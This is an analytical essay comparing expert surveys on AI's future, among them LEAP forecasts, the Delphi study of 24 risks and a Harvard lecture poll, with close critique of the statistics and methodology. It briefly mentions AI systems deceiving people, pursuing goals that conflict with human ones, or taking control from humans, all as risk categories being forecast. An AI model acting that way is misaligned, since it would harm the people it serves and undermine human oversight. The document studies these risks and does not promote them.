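Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel in 2025 how much electricity AI will use. The median expert expected AI to account for 7% of US consumption in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. These forecasts don't assume any particular speed of AI progress. If all other consumption stayed the same, a 12% share would mean AI used 13.5 times as much electricity as it does now and total US consumption rose by an eighth.

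The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect much less, at 4% in 2030 and 8% in 2050. Even assuming rapid progress, they expect 7.4% in 2030, about the same as LEAP's experts expect overall. They also expect generative AI to assist a smaller share of work hours in 2030, at 10% compared with 18% for LEAP's experts. Profession alone probably doesn't explain these gaps, because LEAP's own economists rarely differ much from its other experts. An electricity company planning for 2030 would do better to prepare for both surveys' forecasts than to choose one.

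LEAP's experts also expect many more people to use AI for companionship. Their median overall forecast is that 15% of US adults will do so at least once a day by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. Companionship here includes emotional support and social interaction as well as simulated relationships.

### Health, wealth and happiness

In June and July 2026, wave 10 included questions about some of the benefits people hope AI will bring. All the forecasts below, even those for 2050 or 2100, depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

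| Median expert's forecast | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The difference in deaths is more than a million a year. Many forecasters wrote that they doubted new AI-discovered treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the number of deaths high. Some thought AI might help more by making poor countries richer.

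The life expectancy forecasts are less dramatic when compared with past gains. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and the forecasts for 2100 cover the same length of time, 77 years. They imply that slow AI progress would bring less than half the earlier gain, and that rapid progress would bring about a quarter more than the earlier gain. Many forecasters thought the gains would go disproportionately to people with higher incomes.

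The experts also expect rich countries to gain more than poor ones. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than double their rate of about 2% over the past two decades, and emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Poorer countries would grow faster than they do now but catch up more slowly, because their lead in growth rates would shrink from more than 2 percentage points to about 1. Some panellists argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

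The 5% figure is well above the 3.5% that the economists in Karger's study expect for the US if progress is rapid. The mix of professions probably explains part of the gap. In LEAP's forecasts of US growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median was 4.0% among economists, 5.5% among computer scientists and 6.0% among industry and policy experts.

The forecasters don't expect any of this to make people much happier. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances, and no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. The economists in Karger's study even expect the US score to fall from 6.7 to 6.5 by 2050 if progress is rapid.

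Panellists pointed out that the average had barely moved through the financial crisis or the pandemic. That is a good reason to forecast little change, but life could improve without the average rising, because people who live longer and earn more may also raise their idea of what a 10 would be.

### Will the effect be good?

In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on AI timelines, panellists forecast the direction of AI's effects as well as their size. They judged AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years and whether it would make people better or worse at several things. The questions didn't specify how fast AI would progress.

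| Share of each group who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat or very positive effect on the US | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People to get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Superforecasters expect AI to have slightly less impact than experts do, but they are more likely to think the impact will be good.

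Experts are also more likely than the public to think AI will make people better at making difficult decisions (58.3% versus 36.9%). The two groups nearly agree about relationships. The shares of experts who expect AI to be good for the country and bad for relationships add up to 125.9% (57.5% plus 68.4%), so at least a quarter of the experts must expect both. They may think that better medicine and higher incomes outweigh the loss, or that relationships will suffer only slightly, but the survey answers don't distinguish between these views.

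An older survey found a similar mix of hopes and fears. In October and November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology developers, executives, academics and others about AI's effects by 2040. *Experts’ answers to questions about AI’s impact on individuals and society* reports that more than half expected mostly good effects on healthcare, transport, daily work and the economy. More than half expected mostly bad effects on privacy, wealth inequality, elections, warfare, human rights and civility. Most were also more worried than hopeful about relationships and job opportunities. In a national poll the centre ran alongside the survey, two-thirds of Americans expected AI to harm privacy, and respondents were most hopeful about healthcare.

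The centre calls its expert survey a "nonscientific canvassing", and only about 250 people answered the multiple-choice questions. They weren't a random sample, so the percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general in 2023. The same limit applies to the centre's newer canvassing, for which it invited more than 4,000 experts. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) puts the number of responses at 386. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, according to The Center Square's *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI*. The written answers are more useful than the percentages, because a worry can be worth investigating even if few people share it. In the newer round, experts warned less about a sudden disaster than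 about people slowly losing control as they leave more decisions to AI.

LEAP's 57.5% is also easy to misread. It is a share of experts, not the probability that AI will turn out well. An expert who sees a 90% chance that AI makes Americans healthier and richer and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe could reasonably answer "somewhat positive", and everyone in the majority could hold that same view.

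## How likely experts think serious harm is

An expert may expect AI to do far more good than harm and still think a deadly accident is likely. In wave 9 of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A newspaper could accurately call either figure "the chance of an AI disaster".

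Before using one of these figures, a reader should check how large the harm must be, by when it must happen, what the forecast assumes, and what counts as AI causing it.

Size makes the biggest difference here. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, or 16 million times as many as 50.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year if large language models, the AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These are yearly risks, so they add up over time. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 25 years would be 1 − 0.985²⁵,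 or about 31%.

The 1.5% estimate also applies only if AI has those abilities, so anyone using the estimate has to check how many of them existing models already have.

Causes are harder to define. The 0.3% covers human-caused epidemics, whether or not AI is involved. LEAP asked more narrowly about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but forecasters may still interpret that phrase differently. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president launches an attack in response, one forecaster may blame the AI and another the president.

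### A major harm event

LEAP's death threshold for a major harm event is much easier to reach than its dollar threshold. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, whereas $100 billion is almost five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. Most events that qualify will probably do so because of the deaths, and many could be no larger than disasters that already happen without AI.

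The median superforecaster gave such an event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the US public. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

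Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a major harm event, if one happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of such an event gives overall chances of 31% by 2035 and 15.5% by 2031. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 35% and 17.5%.

As with the dates for AGI, multiplying the medians from two questions gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 40%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2035, if it comes at all, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 62% and 50%, and their product is 31%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances of 36%, 18.6% and 45% by 2035, so the true median is 36%. The product of the medians would be exact if the experts who think the event more likely always expect it sooner too, which is plausible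 but not certain.

The experts' answers imply a fairly steady yearly risk. A risk of 4% a year from mid-2026 would add up to 20% by the end of 2031, a little above their figure, and to 32% by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050, both very close to theirs. Someone who expects AI to become far more powerful might expect the yearly risk to keep climbing through the 2040s. It could stay level if safeguards improve as fast as AI does, or the panellists may just have chosen round numbers.

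### A global catastrophe

LEAP counts an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition excludes a slower decline in population. It also excludes a future in which AI takes control from humans without killing many of them, which some people would consider just as bad.

| Median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
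|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The 2030 ratio is less reliable than the others because it depends on a slow-progress median of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. Few people can reliably tell a chance that small from 1 in 500, and a median of 1 in 500 would have made the ratio exactly five. The gap between the scenarios is smallest for 2030, at less than 1 percentage point, and reaches 8 points by 2100.

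The overall risk weights the risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario:

overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

For example, a forecaster might give slow progress a 45% chance, moderate 40% and rapid 15%, and put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, 2% and 5% respectively. Her overall risk is 0.45 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 2%. Another forecaster might agree with her about the risk in each scenario but give slow progress 20%, moderate 40% and rapid 40%, which makes his overall risk 3%. The experts' 23% for rapid progress in LEAP's first year can't be used as a weight in this formula, because it was a forecast share of votes.

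LEAP also asked experts for the overall risk directly. Their answers were 0.3%, 2% and 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on automated forecasts. The 2% for 2050 is closer to the figure for slow progress than to the one for rapid progress, as we would expect from people who think rapid progress unlikely. The 5% for 2100 is more surprising. If rapid progress has a 15% chance, it contributes only 1.5 percentage points, so the other two scenarios must contribute 3.5. Their average risk would then be about 4%, twice the figure for slow progress alone. Either the experts see considerable danger in moderate progress, which would leave AI another 70 years to improve, or the medians are inconsistent because they come from different people.

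The institute now puts similar questions to AI models. On September 10, 2026, the median answer from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models' median was 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100.

An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, a good reason to take these answers seriously. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so it can't show whether a model has any skill at forecasting 2050. The four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may share many assumptions.

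### How much of the risk comes from AI

Experts in Wave 9 also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk. AI's median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

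The 67% matches 10% divided by 15% only by coincidence. An example with three invented experts shows that a median of ratios can differ from a ratio of medians.

| Expert | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The medians of 10% and 15% match LEAP's, yet the median share is 50%. For the same reason, we can't find the experts' median total risk in the slow scenario by dividing the 2% risk from AI by the 30% share. That gives 6.7%, but the actual median could be well above or below it.

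The overall forecasts, which aren't conditional on a particular speed of AI progress, put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI are about half as high.

Some disasters that experts blame on AI might have happened anyway, and AI might prevent others, for example by speeding up the search for a vaccine. A share of 67% therefore doesn't mean that a world without AI would avoid two-thirds of the danger. In their written reasons, panellists who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave low shares rejected this and treated the main dangers from other sources as substantial. So two panellists could expect the same wars and pandemics but give very different shares because they disagree about what counts as caused by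 AI.

### Cybercrime, authoritarian rule and limits on AI releases

Wave 9 also covered harms that could be serious without killing anyone. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion in 2022. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, those forecasts rise to $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 reach at least $93 billion. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase, and the more pessimistic argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

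These forecasts are less alarming than they look, because even the $70 billion forecast for rapid progress implies that losses will grow more slowly than they did between 2022 and 2025. At that earlier rate, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031.

The two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, although the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The forecasters presumably reasoned that, in a world heading for rapid progress, criminals would already have better tools by the end of 2026. A year with $70 billion of losses wouldn't count as a major harm event by LEAP's definition, because the losses would be spread over many separate crimes.

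To measure authoritarian rule, LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian. It now classes two that way, China and Russia. In their overall forecasts, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the number to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Panellists who forecast high numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

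The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25% as the chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies slide into authoritarianism. Those eight are the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada. But if the question counts whichever economies are largest in 2040, an authoritarian country could also raise the total by growing into the top ten. Either change could also happen for reasons unrelated to AI. To estimate how much AI adds, we would have to compare the 25% with the same forecast for slow AI progress.

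Governments may act before such harms occur. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 50% that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU will, for safety reasons, restrict an AI system's first release to the public. The experts' median was 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. Those who expected early restrictions pointed out that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model voluntarily, and that the EU's AI Act would give regulators new powers in August 2026. Those who expected later restrictions thought that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

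Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. The 50% is therefore lower than the chance the panel would give to any serious government intervention.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered a shorter period and many more kinds of harm. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. According to MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, the main question was how likely a given risk was, over the next five years, to cause harm at each of five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each expert divided 100 points among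 the levels, and the researchers averaged the points across experts.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

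| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

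"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with ours. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained above 5%.

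The 10% line has no special significance, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could move a risk across it. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and a different group of experts could easily have put the risks at 11% or 12% below the line. The count of five risks is therefore much less reliable than the finding that mitigations lowered the average for every risk. The researchers also described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined very different policies.

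The figures are means, so a worried minority can raise them considerably. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel where most people answered 10% or less. The experts typically expected substantial harm, but they disagreed most about the worst outcomes, and the number of points they gave to catastrophe varied widely.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported this result under a headline that continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The headline misreports an average probability as a share of scientists. It also confuses AI developing dangerous capabilities with those capabilities causing catastrophic harm. An expert could be certain that AI will learn to deceive people or design weapons and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%.

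### What counted as catastrophic

Harm could reach the catastrophic level in any of ten areas. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, the abolition of human rights on a huge scale, permanent authoritarian rule, and a global loss of privacy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level any of them reached.

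The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, described the result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is accurate, but readers are likely to remember the million deaths. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 13% may have been thinking mainly of a society where people can no longer tell what is true.

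The thresholds also aren't equally severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. On the money scale, severe losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do more damage than that in a year.

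It is unclear whether the $100 billion of damage had to come from one disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as an "event", but the experts were asked about harm over five years. One expert, writing about unfair discrimination, thought pragmatic mitigations "will struggle to keep it under $20 billion annually". Five years at that rate add up to $100 billion, which suggests that this expert was adding up ordinary losses over the whole period. If others did the same, some of the study's "catastrophes" are long series of wrongly rejected loan and job applications. Those harms would be real, but preparing for them is different from preparing for an epidemic.

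### How much weight the figures can bear

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because generalists would struggle to compare 24 technical categories, but they acknowledge that specialists may be poorly calibrated and more worried than other experts. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. This may have raised the ratings further, since people often study a problem because it worries them. The number of qualified raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

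The result for environmental harm is also the hardest to believe. With mitigations in place, the panel rated it as likely to become catastrophic by 2030 as weapons and cyberattacks. Data centres use a lot of energy, but it is difficult to see how they could devastate a continent in five years. The experts may instead have been thinking of $100 billion in accumulated damage.

As a partial check on the severity ratings, all the experts, whatever their field, also picked the risks that concerned them most, up to three from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation second, chosen by 23.5%. If the choices had been spread evenly, no risk would have received more than 12.5%. Both risks are also near the top of the severity ratings, so their high ratings don't come only from specialists in those subjects. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the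 concerns but 20th for severity.

One critic of the Delphi study asked how much its probabilities would change if it had covered harm from all sources. If they barely changed, AI might be adding little risk, and people might just be associating it with existing risks as it becomes part of everything. The study can't rule this out because it asked only about AI. LEAP's questions about catastrophes from any cause are better here, though its panellists also disagreed about how to separate AI from everything else.

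Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is weak reassurance because 20% and 2% also differ by an order of magnitude. The platform question they cite also uses different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses. They also argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing examples from dam safety. Such a risk would surely be intolerable for a dam that might kill a million people. But the comparison needs an estimate of how often the harm will occur, and the researchers describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

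The experts agreed more about who should act. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the companies that develop general-purpose AI. Officials can use that finding even if the study's probabilities are all too high.

### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added

Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more add up to at least 210%. This total is the expected number of categories in which harm becomes catastrophic, at least 2.1 out of 24, and not a probability, which can't exceed 100%. But one disaster can count in several categories. If terrorists used AI to design a biological weapon, the attack would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies might have made it possible.

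The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the categories overlap. If the 24 risks were independent and had exactly these minimum probabilities, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89%. If the less likely catastrophes happened only as part of the most likely one, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, but they didn't ask about the combined probability, so we can't use the study to choose between these extremes. Different experts also rated different risks, so the 24 estimates don't come from a single group of people.

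### Comparing the two studies

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by late 2030. LEAP's experts put the overall chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.3% by the end of 2030. The first figure is about 70 times the second, but they measure different things.

| | LEAP, major harm event | Delphi study, catastrophic harm | LEAP, global catastrophe |
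|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deaths | 50 | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity (over 800 million) |
| Minimum financial damage | $100 billion | $100 billion | Doesn't count |
| Other ways to qualify | None | Loss of democracy, rights, privacy and others | None |
| Latest date | 2050 | Late 2030 | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Cause | AI | One of 24 AI risks at a time | AI |
| Type of summary | Median | Mean | Median |
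| Result | 62% | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk, business as usual | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |

An AI-designed disease that killed 10 million people would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, but it would have to kill more than 800 million to count as a global catastrophe in LEAP. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would also count in the Delphi study but not in LEAP. An expert could therefore answer 20% in the Delphi study and 0.3% in LEAP without contradiction.

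Even LEAP's major harm event doesn't correspond to just one level of the Delphi scale. An accident that kills 50 people and $100 billion of damage would each qualify in LEAP, but on the Delphi scale the accident is "substantial" and the damage is "catastrophic," two levels higher.

LEAP experts' answers imply about a 15.5% chance of a major harm event by 2031, which is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone and below the bottom of that figure's confidence interval. The different thresholds don't explain why LEAP's figure is lower. Any single AI disaster that kills a million people or costs $100 billion would also be a major harm event in LEAP, as would many much smaller accidents, so LEAP's probability should be higher.

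Some of this gap may come from harms that LEAP leaves out, such as the collapse of democracy, and from experts who added up many small losses. Comparing a mean with a median may also explain some of it. The rest would have to reflect a real difference between the panels, perhaps because the Delphi experts specialise in AI risk or were asked to assume that nobody adds new safeguards.

A single panel could settle much of this by giving probabilities for several death tolls, such as at least 50, 100,000, one million and 800 million, using the same date and definition of cause for each. The probability should never be higher for a larger toll than for a smaller one, so panellists could catch inconsistencies in their answers before publication.

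## How the choice of respondents and the wording change the answers

The Delphi study surveyed specialists in AI risk, while LEAP recruited from four professions, so the choice of respondents may explain some of the gap between their figures. Wording can matter as much. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave dates decades apart to two questions with nearly the same meaning.

### Who LEAP invited and who took part

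Murphy and colleagues compiled a separate list for each profession. For computer scientists, they began with the 200 most-cited authors in AI, then added highly cited younger authors and lead authors from the best-reviewed papers at two large conferences. For economists, they used the most-cited authors on technology and growth, a standing panel of prominent US economists and, later, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, they listed contributors to leading language models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, they randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

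Being on these lists is good evidence that someone is respected in their field, but weaker evidence that they understand how AI will affect society. The search for highly cited AI authors, for example, included topics as narrow as machine learning for mineral prospecting.

| Profession | On LEAP's lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
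| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The table groups 280 of the 339 experts by the list on which LEAP found them. Many of the others presumably came through referrals. LEAP asked the people it invited to name two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Asking for the second pair was a sensible precaution, since people tend to recommend their friends. The referrals led to 172 more invitations.

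The superforecasters were much easier to recruit than the experts. LEAP invited 67 and 60 took part, so refusals could have biased that group only slightly, whereas they could have biased the expert group a great deal.

Some experts also left after the first wave. The reported 23% fall in the number of experts may be slightly too high. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 in the second wave, so if only 339 completed any of the first three waves, the fall can't have been more than 18%, unless the two documents count people differently. Industry employees were the hardest to keep as well as the hardest to recruit. The second wave included 57 of the panel's 76 industry employees, compared with 60 of its 68 economists. Between the second and third waves, the number of experts fell by only another 4%.

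### What reweighting can and cannot fix

Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people they first invited. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to improve the world and has long taken an interest in AI risk. The definition of what counts as a tie is deliberately broad, and includes anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received money linked to the movement. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited.

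LEAP corrects such imbalances with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. For example, a sample of 100 respondents might include 28 with ties to effective altruism and 8 who work at leading labs, with 2 people in both groups. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.

1. Multiply the weights of the 28 by 14/28, or 0.5, and the weights of the other 72 by 86/72, or 1.19. People with ties to effective altruism now carry 14% of the total weight.
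2. The lab employees now carry 8.2%. Multiply their weights by 18/8.2, or 2.2, and everyone else's by 82/91.8, or 0.89. They now carry 18%.
3. The second step has pushed the first group's share down to 13.8%. Repeat both steps until the shares stop changing.

After one pass of weighting, a lab employee without ties to effective altruism counts almost six times as much as a person with those ties who works elsewhere. LEAP adjusts for eight traits in this way, including age, experience, continent and education. In the first wave, the weighting lowered the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share from leading labs to 16%.

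Reweighting left the experts' median unchanged on the typical question in the first three waves, and the largest shift on any question was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers. So the two best-known imbalances can't explain much of those results.

That doesn't show that the panel is unbiased, because raking can correct only for measured traits. Suppose LEAP invites 500 experts who believe AI will transform society and 500 who doubt it. If 10% of the believers and 5% of the doubters accept, the panel has 50 believers and 25 doubters. If the two groups have the same mix of ages, degrees and employers, the panel matches the invitation list on every measured trait. Raking then leaves all the weights at 1, and the panel remains two-thirds believers.

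Raking can even make a hidden bias worse. Doubling the weight of the lab employees who answered helps only if they resemble the ones who didn't. If the people closest to the most advanced systems were too busy or too secretive to join, LEAP is giving double weight to their less informed colleagues.

The first three waves also contained no questions about global catastrophes. Ties to effective altruism could easily affect answers to such questions more than answers about robotaxis or drug sales, so the small effect of reweighting in 2025 is only weak evidence that these ties had little effect on the 2026 risk figures.

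LEAP also gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, which is a choice about whose opinion should count. The choice made little difference in the first three waves because the professions mostly agreed. It matters more for forecasts of long-run growth under rapid AI progress, where the economists predicted less growth than the other professions did.

### How far another group's answers can differ

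In March 2026, about 180 people came to a lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, audience members estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's host, covers the 89 people who answered both before and after the lecture. Their median estimate before the lecture was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a very similar question in 2023.

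Most of this difference probably comes from who chose to attend, because few people who dislike a book's thesis spend an evening listening to its author. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed, so although the first group was a Harvard audience, that tells us almost nothing about why they were worried.

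The question had changed too. The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures in which governments step in. It also offered seven ranges instead of a blank space for a number, and an unsure person might settle on the middle one, 40–60%.

After an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the answers of those who had known only a little clearly depended on what they had just heard.

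Anthropic compared its staff with the American public in *The AI Expectations Gap* (2026). In August 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so unfamiliarity with current AI can't explain much of the gap. Anthropic's employees may know more about what is coming. They may also have joined the company because they already expected powerful AI, and many of them will become richer if they are right. We can't determine from the percentages how much each of these matters.

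The heads of AI companies have made still bolder forecasts. Murphy and colleagues collected several, which the table sets beside the closest LEAP forecasts.

| Who and when | Forecast | Closest forecast by LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | 25% chance of AGI by 2039, if it arrives before 2100 |
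| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI probably before the end of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2029 | The same |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI, August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 | The same |

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still counted leaders of top laboratories among the forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years. On jobs, the gap with LEAP is too wide for differences in definition to explain. A forecast of a 4% fall in white-collar jobs was enough to put an expert in the lowest quarter of LEAP's forecasts. The comparison on AGI is less exact, because interview remarks come without exact definitions, while LEAP's definition is detailed and demanding.

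Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP's forecasts as free of the financial incentives that may distort executives' statements. This slightly overstates the panel's independence, since 20 panellists work for five of the largest AI companies and presumably own shares in them. But panellists answer privately and earn prizes for accuracy, whereas a chief executive speaks to investors and future employees. Executives do see systems, though, that panellists outside those companies have never used.

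### Whom to count as an expert

AI researchers know the technology better than the society it will affect. Industry employees know the most about the next few years, but several LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. The answers to those questions may therefore leave out the people who know the most about them.

Economists know how slowly earlier inventions raised productivity, but this may encourage them to assume that AI will be similar, which is one of the main points in dispute. Policy specialists think about institutions and harms that the other professions may overlook, but their own work matters more if AI turns out to be important. Also, 75 of LEAP's 119 policy specialists come from just 17 organisations, so they may have heard many of the same arguments from the same colleagues.

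Superforecasters are the only group chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts, though those were mostly about events much nearer than 2040. They also have the least reason to favour a particular answer, which is an advantage over AI researchers, who are judging the dangers and benefits of their own field.

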